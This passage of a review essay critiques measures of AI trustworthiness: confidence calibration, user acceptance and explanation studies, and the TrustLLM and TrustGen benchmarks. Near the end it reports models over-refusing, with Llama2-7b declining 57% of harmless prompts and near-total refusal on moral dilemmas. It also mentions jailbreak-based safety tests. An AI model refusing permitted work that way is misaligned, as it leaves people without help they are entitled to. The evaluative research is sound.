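They also tested NetTrustScore in a simulation with 400 artificial data sets. It ranked a miscalibrated model above the best possible classifier, which is consistent with the flaw in the formula. In another test, three models predicted which American households owned their homes. NetTrustScore ranked the model with the lowest utility (0.735) first, while AUC ranked the one with the highest (0.744) first. The gap in utility is only about twice the reported uncertainty in each figure, so the simulation is stronger evidence.

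The mathematics is useful, but it leaves out much of the philosophy. Vashistha and Farahi drop Baier's requirement of goodwill and keep only competence, on the grounds that philosophers agree trust requires competence but disagree about what else it requires. But competence can be necessary without being sufficient. If it were sufficient, a skilled surgeon who operated on healthy people for the fees would count as trustworthy.

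Leaving out A, the trustor, also causes practical problems. A ranking helps only a user who has many cases and knows where to set the threshold. A patient deciding whether to have one mole removed needs to know how likely it is to be cancer, and a model with a perfect AUC may still give her a badly wrong probability. Vashistha and Farahi acknowledge that their definition does not apply when someone needs an accurate estimate of risk. They describe leaving out the trustor as a simplification and a first step towards a full account.

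### Confidence in language models

Language models have made confidence easier to obtain, though it is also harder to interpret. A user can ask a chatbot how sure it is. Researchers can also examine the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or ask the same question many times and check how often the answers agree.

The largest models can judge fairly well how likely their answers are to be correct when asked directly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model had to state the probability that its answer was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet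 access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, accuracy and calibration are distinct because the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That comparison is weak, since the two leading models have the same Brier score to three decimal places. The five models that did worse than random guessing are better evidence, because several were reasonably accurate.

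Like NetTrustScore, calibration error (ECE) depends heavily on how often a model is right, which makes it a poor way to compare models that differ in accuracy. Suppose two models claim 100% confidence in everything. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.40, although they express confidence in exactly the same way. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 40 comparisons between pairs of models and found that the more accurate model tended to have the lower ECE, with a bigger advantage when the difference in accuracy was bigger. When they compared models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or controlled for accuracy in other ways, the ranking often reversed. So when a developer announces that a new model is better calibrated, the improvement may be partly or wholly an improvement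 in accuracy.

Stated confidence can also change with the wording of the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small models from the Qwen2.5 family. They asked for confidence as a percentage, as one of five phrases from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. The results were barely related, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.25. In the last format, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer −2, and a pass 0, so a model should answer whenever it is more than two-thirds sure. But when the models had stated confidence of 90% or more, they passed 27% of the time.

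Ghosh and colleagues also found a real case of confidence that was calibrated but not very informative. On 842 questions, they compared the models' stated confidence, converted to probabilities, with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed close to the average success rate of 28%. But agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones and had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so a researcher who looked only at ECE would have picked the less useful signal.

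These models have at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that larger models' confidence is more stable when researchers reword the request for it.

Some developers now try to fix the problem by training models on a proper measure. They use a reward of z − (C − z)², which is 1 point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty. In theory, the reward is highest when a model is accurate and its stated confidence matches its chance of being right. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

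Wang and colleagues trace this to the model's training, in which it generates answers and confidence levels and is adjusted according to the reward. Before training, it gave a confidence below 0.5 less than 5% of the time, so it had few chances to learn when low confidence is rewarded. Training the model first on examples with a wide range of confidence levels improved both calibration and discrimination across five training methods. The weakness therefore seems to come from current training rather than from a permanent limit of language models.

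### What confidence is good for

The best argument for confidence measures is that people have to decide which outputs to rely on, and a survey of users' attitudes can't show them which. A doctor who knows that a model is 95% accurate overall can expect about 5 wrong labels in 100, but she doesn't know which 5. If the model's confidence is low for those 5 and high for the rest, she can send the doubtful cases to a dermatologist and save time on the others. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when its camera system has low confidence. Jiang and colleagues suggest passing doubtful predictions to a human operator.

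A developer who can show that a model's confidence is both calibrated and discriminating has shown something important about its reliability. That is a good reason to measure confidence, but a weaker reason to call the result "trustworthiness". *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it does. Whether people who see a confidence figure rely on the right answers is a separate question about their trust.

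Even excellent confidence scores leave out much of what a doctor would want to know. First, they don't show which patients are most affected by the errors. The melanoma model discussed earlier was about 94% accurate overall but much less accurate on dark skin. If it gave every prediction a confidence of 94%, its calibration error would be close to zero, yet a dark-skinned patient would be told 94% when the true figure is 80%.

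ECE, NetTrustScore and the Brier score also treat all errors made at the same confidence alike. But mistaking a melanoma for a benign lesion may lead to the patient's death, while the opposite mistake usually leads to a biopsy. So these measures leave out the vulnerability that trust involves. Vashistha and Farahi's definition is better here because it allows different errors to be weighted differently.

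Confidence also doesn't show whether a model has good reasons for its answer. In *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers*, Tung, Cho and colleagues (2024) call a prediction trustworthy only if it is correct and rests on plausible reasoning. They describe a model that correctly and confidently labelled a product review as negative, mainly because of words such as "back", "the" and "through". When they removed some of these words, the model labelled the review positive, although it still contained phrases like "too slow" and "give up". Across about 8,000 predictions that people had assessed, confidence did not reliably separate those with plausible reasons from those without. Requiring plausible reasoning may be too strict for some uses, since a model could find a real pattern that people do not recognise, but a model that relies on accidental patterns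 is likely to fail when they change.

A model's stated confidence may also differ from its internal confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls agreement between the two "faithful calibration". For example, a model is not faithfully calibrated if it outputs "I'm certain" but gives a different answer each time someone repeats the question. This mismatch matters if we want models to be honest as well as right, but ECE cannot detect it because it compares stated confidence only with accuracy.

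Other failures happen before a model makes any predictions. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) divides a data analysis into four steps: choosing data to represent a real-world goal, turning the goal into a mathematical problem, choosing an algorithm, and writing the code. Trust can break down at any step. For example, in a study of small loans in poor countries, the average effect could be positive even if only a few borrowers benefited and others were worse off. A model could estimate that average with perfectly calibrated confidence and still mislead a government that wanted to know whether most borrowers gain.

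Finally, confidence measures do not measure the conduct of the people behind the model. If the maker lowers the threshold for "melanoma" to earn more biopsy fees, more patients have biopsies they do not need. The model's probabilities and AUC do not change, so it is as trustworthy as before by Vashistha and Farahi's measure.

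## Trust measured as user acceptance

Some researchers study users and measure trust by whether they accept what a model tells them. An early and influential example is *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions. The paper starts from the practical concern that people who do not trust a model will not use it.

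Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish two senses of trust. Trusting a prediction means trusting it enough to act on it, and trusting a model means trusting it to behave reasonably after deployment. Both definitions are circular, since they use "trust" to explain trust. Ribeiro and colleagues also write "accept (trust)" at one point, as if accepting and trusting were the same.

### LIME's simulated users

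LIME explains a prediction by altering the input many times and recording how the model's output changes. If a model labels a book review "positive", LIME deletes words at random, runs the model on each altered review, and fits a simple formula that gives every word a weight. Altered reviews closer to the original count more in fitting the formula. The user sees a short list of the most influential words and their weights.

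To find out whether these lists help people decide which predictions to trust, Ribeiro and colleagues began with simulated users. They trained several kinds of classifier to label reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, and then took these steps:

1. They picked a quarter of the features (roughly, the words) at random and declared them "untrustworthy". These stood for words that a sensible person would not want a model to depend on, such as names in an email header.
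2. They removed the untrustworthy words from a test review and ran the classifier again. If the label changed, they marked the original prediction "untrustworthy". If it stayed the same, they marked it "trustworthy".
3. The simulated user saw only the explanation, a list of up to ten words. It ignored the weights of any untrustworthy words on the list, and rejected the prediction if the remaining weights pointed to the opposite label.
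4. They compared the simulated user's decisions with the marks from step 2.

Suppose LIME explains a "positive" prediction for a review by listing the words "superb" (+0.3), "paperback" (+0.4) and "slow" (−0.5). The weights add up to +0.2. If "paperback" is one of the untrustworthy words, removing it makes the total negative (−0.2), so the simulated user rejects the prediction.

The measure of success was the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the predictions the user trusted that really were "trustworthy", and recall is the share of all "trustworthy" predictions that the user trusted:

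F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A user with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 would have an F1 score of 0.72. Over 100 runs, LIME had a higher average F1 than three other explanation methods, for every classifier and both sets of reviews.

The rules partly favoured LIME. Two of the rival methods list words without giving each word's contribution, so for these methods the simulated user rejected a prediction if the list included even one untrustworthy word. One of the two picked its words at random. When a quarter of all words are untrustworthy, the chance that ten random words include none of them is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so the user would have rejected nearly every prediction. The third rival is a fairer comparison because it was judged by the same rule as LIME, and it still lost.

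The experiment tests whether a perfectly logical reader can learn from a short list of words what a model depends on. That is worth knowing, but it has little to do with trust. The simulated user has nothing to lose, is never in a hurry, and always knows which words to object to. A prediction can also count as trustworthy when it is wrong, for example if a classifier labels an angry review "positive" and removing the untrustworthy words doesn't change the label.

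### LIME's human users

Ribeiro and colleagues then ran experiments with people. They trained two classifiers to sort messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". One was 94.0% accurate on held-out messages, but it relied on accidental patterns in the data. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. For the other classifier, they removed many such words, which lowered its accuracy on the messages to 88.6%. On web pages about religion, however, the second classifier was more accurate, at 69.0% compared with 57.3% for the first.

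Online workers with no training in machine learning looked at explanations from two classifiers and said which would do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 workers, and in every version they were good at picking the second classifier, even though the first was more accurate on the messages.

In the best-known experiment, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf but no husky stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them right, and asked whether they trusted it to work well in the real world. Ten students said they did. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

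Ribeiro and colleagues counted a fall in trust as success here, so they did not simply equate more acceptance with better explanations. But the experiment included no good classifier for comparison, and the students answered the same questions twice, so some may have guessed that the explanations were supposed to change their minds. We can't tell whether the explanations made people more discerning or only more suspicious.

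### Agreement, switching and acceptance rates

Researchers who study real decisions usually record what people do with a system's advice. In *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) reviewed 83 papers reporting experiments on trust in AI. Twenty-five of them derived measures from participants' behaviour, and 18 of those counted how often people followed the system's recommendations, a measure called compliance or agreement.

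Agreement overstates a system's influence, because people sometimes reach the same answer on their own. Suppose a doctor labels 100 moles, then sees the model's labels, which match hers on 80. If she ignores the model, her agreement rate is still 80%. A colleague in the same position who changes her mind on 10 of the 20 disputed moles has an agreement rate of 90%. The two rates look similar, although the colleague took the model's advice on half of the disputed moles and the first doctor never did.

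The switch ratio measures this directly. It is how often people who at first disagree with the system later adopt its answer, so it is 0% for the first doctor and 50% for the second. Only three of the papers used it. It requires people to give their own answer before they see the system's, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. In the seven papers that studied working prototypes, people saw the system's answer straight away.

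Vereschak and colleagues recommend calling all of these "trust-related behavioral measures" rather than measures of trust, because people can follow advice they don't trust and may also disregard advice they do trust.

Programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot suggest code while a programmer types, and the vendor can log which suggestions she accepts, rejects or edits, so acceptance is easy to count on a very large scale. Baltes and colleagues point out that employees of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which all have a commercial interest in adoption, have coauthored papers on trust in these tools, and that some of these papers treat adoption or a high acceptance rate as trust. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) lists acceptance rate as one of three common measures of programmers' trust, along with surveys and interviews. The study doesn't use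 acceptance rate, partly because acceptance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude, and partly because many programmers now prefer to get code through a chat window, where acceptance is harder to calculate.

Acceptance rates are still useful for studying acceptance itself. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) uses a company's logs to find out how accepted suggestions differ from rejected ones. Because it treats acceptance as a behaviour worth explaining in its own right, it does not narrow the meaning of trustworthy AI.

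### The argument against equating acceptance with trust

One of Baltes and colleagues' two objections is that acceptance has many causes besides trust, such as time pressure, the task and the consequences of a mistake. A programmer on a deadline may accept code she would otherwise have rewritten, even though her opinion of the tool hasn't changed.

Evidence suggests that acceptance depends partly on the task. Khati and colleagues report that programmers are less likely to accept suggestions when editing test files, and that they accept suggestions of several lines less often for small changes than for large ones. Khati and colleagues list these as influences on trust, but they may only affect how useful a suggestion is. One programmer interviewed for *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools* (2023) complained of "visual clutter" when the tool offered code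 they already knew how to write. A log would record each of those suggestions as rejected, even if the programmer knew the code was correct.

In the same interviews, programmers said that the stakes and complexity of a task also affected their trust, which complicates the objection. If acceptance drops on a high-stakes project, the acceptance rate can't show whether programmers trust the tool less for that project or trust it as much as before but are less willing to take the risk.

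Programmers may also be trusting their company's checks rather than the tool. Most companies test new code automatically and have a colleague review it. Baltes and colleagues suggest that programmers come to trust this process to catch the assistant's mistakes, and call the result "trust laundering". This would help explain why so many programmers use assistants whose accuracy they distrust.

Their other objection is that even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was deserved. Suppose programmers accept 30% of a tool's suggestions, then 40% after an update. The new version may write better code, or it may write code that looks better but has the same security holes. A vendor that only wants to raise the acceptance rate has no reason to check which is true.

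### Do explanations lead people to accept the right answers?

Researchers can answer that question with experiments, because they know which of the system's outputs are wrong. LIME was designed in the hope that explanations would help people accept good predictions and reject bad ones, and many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues, including Ribeiro, noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in those studies was nearly always much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. This is a problem because when the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will improve their results, whether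 or not they can tell good advice from bad.

Bansal and colleagues used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, and they earned more for correct answers. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Each condition had about 100 participants. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of phrases LIME highlighted, and for the questions it was a short written argument.

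The AI's advice helped people, but adding explanations didn't measurably improve their accuracy further. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when LIME's highlights for the predicted label were added. Explanations had no significant benefit on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

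The book reviews were a partial exception. There, the explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see those mistakes. There were so few mistakes (8 in each set of reviews and 7 in the questions) that a few unusual items could make a large difference.

Language models have changed the kind of explanation people see. A chatbot usually adds a fluent paragraph supporting its answer, which may not describe how the model reached it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such paragraphs on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The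 response included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

The first two columns of figures below come from Kim and colleagues, and the other two follow from them:

| Theta's response included | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Agreed overall | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 72.7% | 44.5% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 47.7% |
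| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 51.5% |

People who saw only sources answered correctly most often. Sources raised their agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, while explanations raised agreement with both. A researcher who measured trust by overall agreement would therefore conclude that explanations alone were the best way to build trust and sources alone the worst.

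When people saw only Theta's answers, they agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. The figures would be different with easier questions or a more accurate AI.

Sources seem to have helped mainly the people who read them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Those who clicked may already have been more careful. The sources were real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that false or broken links could make a bad answer look more credible.

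Some of Theta's explanations contained contradictions that refuted its answers. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but followed it with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time even when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3% when it did not. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so differences between questions may account for some of the gap.

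Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, interprets both experiments as showing that explanations persuade people without helping them discriminate, unless the explanations contain something the reader can check. Lumbroso also cites a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, including Bansal, in which explanations based on similar examples did improve people's decisions.

### False trust when people cannot check

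Readers often lack the knowledge or time to check anything. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian university entrance exam, along with a language model's answers. There were five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus of 25 cents per correct judgement.

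One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's full reasoning trace, the text that it generated before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. For the other two groups, a second model had written either an argument that the answer was right or arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues measured what they call false trust:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

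| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and increase false trust, but their figures do not support this well. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which they attribute to those people's limited knowledge of the subjects. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers, so they were informative in this sample. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by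 about 4 points.

The paper recommends presenting arguments on both sides, the condition with the lowest false trust and the fewest wrong answers accepted. The recommendation is plausible, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a 7-point difference between two groups could easily be chance.

False trust also depends on the AI's accuracy. Someone who accepts every answer has a false trust of 50% if the AI is right half the time and 5% if it is right 95% of the time, though she is equally uncritical in both cases. The measure is therefore suitable for comparing explanations of the same answers, as it is used here, but not for comparing different AI systems.

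After each problem in the study, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, and for 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The one-sided arguments were also the only explanations that made participants accept more wrong answers, so a developer who chose explanations by asking users which were helpful would have picked them.

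### When acceptance is a fair proxy

That result supports the main defence of behavioural measures, that questionnaires are worse. People risk nothing by saying "I trust this system", which economists would call cheap talk, but acting on its advice can lead to large losses. Baltes and colleagues accept part of this argument. Parents who leave their children with a babysitter show trust in a way that ticking a box does not, because they make themselves vulnerable. Many questionnaires are also weak. Vereschak and colleagues found 24 that consisted of a single question. Trust ratings can also fail to reflect what people do, as in the study of clinicians described earlier.

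But acting on advice is better evidence of trust than talk only if the person would lose something by being wrong, and often they would lose very little. Kim and colleagues paid every participant $3.75 regardless of their answers. In the study by Palod and colleagues, a misplaced "yes" cost 25 cents. Even at work, the consequences may fall on somebody else. Baltes and colleagues note that bugs in AI-generated code may appear only after the programmer who accepted it has left the company.

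Acceptance is a better proxy for trust when researchers use it to compare groups. Baltes and colleagues cite Schmidt and colleagues' argument that behaviour can stand in for trust when researchers compare two ways of presenting the same advice. Suppose a hospital gives all its doctors the same diagnostic model, but a randomly chosen half see it under a famous brand name and the rest see it under an unknown one. Deadlines, patients and risks will be about the same in both groups. If the first group accepts more of the model's labels, the famous brand has probably increased their trust, provided that doctors in both groups can easily reject a label. The comparison doesn't measure how much either group trusts the model or whether the model deserves more trust.

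Even in a well-run experiment, explanations make it harder to infer trust from acceptance, because they can change what people accept without changing whom they trust. If an AI says that most South Americans do not live in Brazil and explains that Brazil has 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, a reader can do the division herself. She has to trust the two figures, but she doesn't have to take the AI's word for the conclusion. A programmer who reads a suggested function line by line before accepting it can likewise judge the code for herself. When acceptance rises after a tool starts explaining its answers, users may trust it more, or they may accept more answers because they can check them.

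## Trustworthiness measured as a set of benchmark scores

A model can give accurate confidence estimates and be accepted by its users, yet still leak patients' records or work badly for some groups. Researchers who want to cover more of these properties run a model on many standard tests, called benchmarks, and publish the scores together as a measure of its trustworthiness. To choose the tests, they first need a list of the properties a trustworthy system should have.

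### The official lists

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the work of an expert group, set out seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions and keep control of the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, reliable and secure, and there is a fallback plan if it fails.
- Privacy and data governance: the system protects personal data, and only people with a legitimate reason can get access to it.
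- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with AI, and can get an explanation of its decisions that suits them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, disabled people can use it, and the people it affects have a say in its design.
- Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits society, including future generations.
- Accountability: somebody answers for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

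Several of these requirements are about organisations. If the melanoma model gives a patient a wrong result, the hospital decides how she can complain, and a court may decide who pays. A researcher could not learn either of these things by running the software.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) also lists seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is valid, meaning that it meets the requirements of its intended use, and reliable. It is safe, and it can withstand attacks and recover from failures. Its makers are open about it and accountable for it, and people can understand how and why it produces its output. It protects privacy and treats people fairly, which includes controlling harmful bias. Human oversight and the environment don't have their own headings. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness, and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds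 to human judgement.

These lists are fairly typical. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reviews of AI principles and found that the principles they shared covered all seven EU requirements. But the reviews disagreed about where trust belongs. One listed trust as a separate principle alongside fairness and privacy, and another grouped "trustworthiness" with reliability, safety and security. So the word sometimes refers to one item on the list rather than the whole list.

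After publishing its guidelines, the EU group released a checklist that companies can use to assess their own products. Papademas and colleagues consider self-assessment too subjective. They propose treating the requirements and their components as a network and scoring them with PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. The calculation is objective once the network exists, but someone has to decide what it includes and which items are linked, so some subjectivity remains.

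### How researchers shorten the lists

*Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) broadly defines trustworthy machine learning as reliable, ethical, transparent and developed with security and privacy in mind. The survey then covers only robustness when the data change, robustness against deliberate attacks, interpretability and fairness.

They say they chose these topics partly because the problems are connected. A model trained to tell sea turtles from tortoises may learn to look for blue water, much as the classifier in the husky experiment learned to look for snow. It will then fail on a turtle that has come ashore. This is a robustness problem, and an interpretability method can reveal the mistake. If a model that assesses job applicants picks up on race in the same way, that is a fairness problem.

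This is a good way to organise a survey of methods, because a technique that stops a model from using the water may also stop it from using race. But it selects properties for their common technical cause rather than for their importance to the people who depend on the system, so it leaves out accountability, which has no such cause. Liu and colleagues also take the standard of fairness as given and study how to meet it, leaving others to decide what is fair.

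Lists of trustworthiness categories for language models vary too. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues describe one with seven main categories, including resistance to misuse and adherence to social norms, but none for privacy or accountability. Another has eight, including privacy and accountability. A model that leaks personal data could do well on the first list and badly on the second.

### How fairness becomes a number

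McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, looked for ways to measure each of the EU's seven requirements in 63 publications. Fairness had by far the most developed metrics. A common one, statistical parity, compares how often a model makes a favourable prediction for each of two groups:

parity difference = favourable rate in group A − favourable rate in group B

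Suppose a bank's model approves loans for 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The difference in approval rates is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, and a model that approved both groups at the same rate would score 0.

A parity difference of 0 doesn't guarantee fair treatment. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 50 of each would repay it. The model approves exactly the 50 men who would repay, but picks 50 women at random. The approval rates are equal, so the parity difference is 0, yet the bank turns away about 25 women who would have repaid. A different metric, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among people who would repay. Those rates are 100% for men and about 50% for women, a difference of about 0.5.

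In other cases, parity is the wrong aim. Melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin, so a model that labelled moles "melanoma" equally often in every group would be making mistakes. Metrics can also conflict. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* that making a model fairer between groups may make it less fair between individuals, so whoever picks the metric makes a value judgement.

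All of these metrics leave out accessibility, which is part of the EU group's fairness requirement. McCormack and Bendechache found no established metric for it. NIST warns that a system whose predictions are balanced between groups may still be inaccessible to disabled people. For example, if a blind customer can't use the bank's website, she never applies for a loan and doesn't appear in the approval rates.

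Transparency has fewer metrics, and one common substitute is circular. According to McCormack and Bendechache, researchers often judge explanations of a model's output by whether they increase users' trust. But transparency is on the EU's list because it is supposed to make trust deserved. If researchers measure it by users' trust, a persuasive explanation with no useful information will count as transparency.

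### TrustLLM

Researchers have since combined many such metrics into test suites for language models. An influential early suite is *TrustLLM*, which Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran on 16 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They reviewed 500 papers and identified eight aspects of trustworthiness: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They wrote that language models "must appropriately reflect" such characteristics to be trustworthy.

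The TrustLLM benchmark tests only six of the dimensions in Sun and colleagues' definition of trustworthiness. The project's website, *A Comprehensive Study of Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, attributes the omission of the others to "the difficulty of benchmarking transparency and accountability". A perfect score would therefore not show that a model is trustworthy by that definition.

A benchmark that scores a model's responses to prompts cannot show who will be held responsible for a wrong diagnosis, but researchers can examine the developer instead. McCormack and Bendechache describe the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they make public. Its results showed that developers disclosed almost nothing about how their models affect people and markets.

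TrustLLM has more than 30 datasets. These are examples of its tests:

| Property | What the model has to do | What counts as good |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Answer factual questions without reference material | Right answers |
| Safety | Respond to 1,300 prompts based on 13 ways of getting round safety training | Refusals |
| Fairness | Predict people's salary levels from details such as sex and race | No significant difference between groups |
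| Robustness | Do language tasks after someone has tampered with the text | Few successful attacks |
| Privacy | Respond to requests for personal information from the emails of Enron employees | Refusals, or wrong information |
| Machine ethics | Judge whether actions are right or wrong | Agreement with people's judgements |

These tests found that nearly all the models leaked some information from the Enron emails, and that even GPT-4, the best at recognising stereotypes, was right only 65% of the time.

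The salary test measures fairness with a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance if the model treated both groups alike. TrustLLM counts a higher p-value as fairer. This is questionable because a p-value depends on the number of people as well as the size of the gap. If a model predicts a high salary for 60% of men and 40% of women, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.37 with ten people in each group and practically zero with a thousand. A model that guessed at random would also usually get a high p-value, although nobody should rely on such a model.

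The suite also scores nine of the 27 tasks on the website at least partly by how often the model refuses to answer. In eight of these, refusing more often improves the score. A model that refused every request would get full marks on all eight, though it would fail the nine tasks scored by correct answers.

Only one task penalises refusal. It uses harmless prompts that look dangerous, and Llama2-7b refused 57% of them. Sun and colleagues noticed that models with strong safety scores often had this problem, and suspected that they had memorised examples instead of learning to recognise harmful intent. Another task gave models moral dilemmas with no clear answer, and the Llama 2 models got nearly perfect scores by refusing 99.9% of the time. Refusing to answer a dilemma is defensible, but a doctor who wanted help thinking through a hard decision might not call it trustworthy.

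### TrustGen

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor called TrustGen, which several of the same researchers worked on. Questions in fixed tests can end up in a model's training data. To address this, one part of TrustGen gathers fresh material, partly from the web, and another turns it into test cases. A third part varies the wording so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

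Huang and colleagues tested 19 language models, 10 models that take both images and text, and 8 image generators. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of them, but the scoring method is still instructive. For language models, TrustGen added a seventh category, advanced AI risk, to TrustLLM's six. The official lists are still broader:

| Property | EU list | NIST list | TrustLLM's tests | TrustGen's tests |
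|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Human oversight | Yes | No separate heading | No | No |
| Society and environment | Yes | No separate heading | No | No |

TrustLLM's main chart ranks the models on each task, which hides how far apart their scores are. TrustGen gives each model a score out of 100 for each property. This is more informative, but Huang and colleagues also average the scores into a single "trustworthiness score".

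### What an average hides

Suppose one model scores 90 each for truthfulness, safety and fairness but 30 for privacy, and another scores 75 on all four. Both average 75. A hospital could perhaps use the second model with patients' records, but it would be reckless to use the first.

NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests looking at the lowest score instead. This would change some of TrustGen's results for models that take both images and text:

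| Model | Average | Lowest score | Weakest property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.46 | 61.71 | Privacy |
| GPT-4o | 70.08 | 56.67 | Privacy |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.43 | 44.52 | Privacy |
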